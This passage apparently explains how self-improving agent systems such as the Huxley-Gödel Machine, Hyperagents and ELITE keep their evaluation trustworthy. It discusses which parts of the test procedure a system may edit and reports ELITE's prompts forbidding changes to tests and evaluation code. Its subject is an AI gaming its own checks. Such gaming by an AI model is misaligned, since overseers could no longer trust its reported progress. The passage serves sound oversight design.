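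A system could still be allowed to edit much of its evaluation procedure, as long as it can't change the standard of success or the tasks in the final test. It has to decide which agents to test, on how many tasks, and when to give up on an agent. Bad edits to these decisions waste tests or promote the wrong agents, but the final test would expose the damage. *FreeEvolve* already leaves the choice of tasks and repetitions to Claude Code.

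A fixed test also becomes less useful as agents improve. At 88.3 percent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agents fail only about seven of the 60 Pro tasks, too few to distinguish good edits from lucky ones. Someone then has to supply harder tasks. *Hyperagents* suggests generating new tasks as the agents improve, but a lower score on a harder test can't be used to judge progress unless older agents take it too. An archive of old agents makes that possible, though they have to be tested again. Evidence that an edit helped on the old test does not automatically apply to the new one, and Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to the evaluator.

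ELITE removes the score but still relies on a fixed standard. Its prompts forbid changes to the tests, the evaluation code and the code that runs the search, and the same frozen model judges every edit. The standard is therefore whatever that model rates as good code, which is harder to inspect than a list of tasks.
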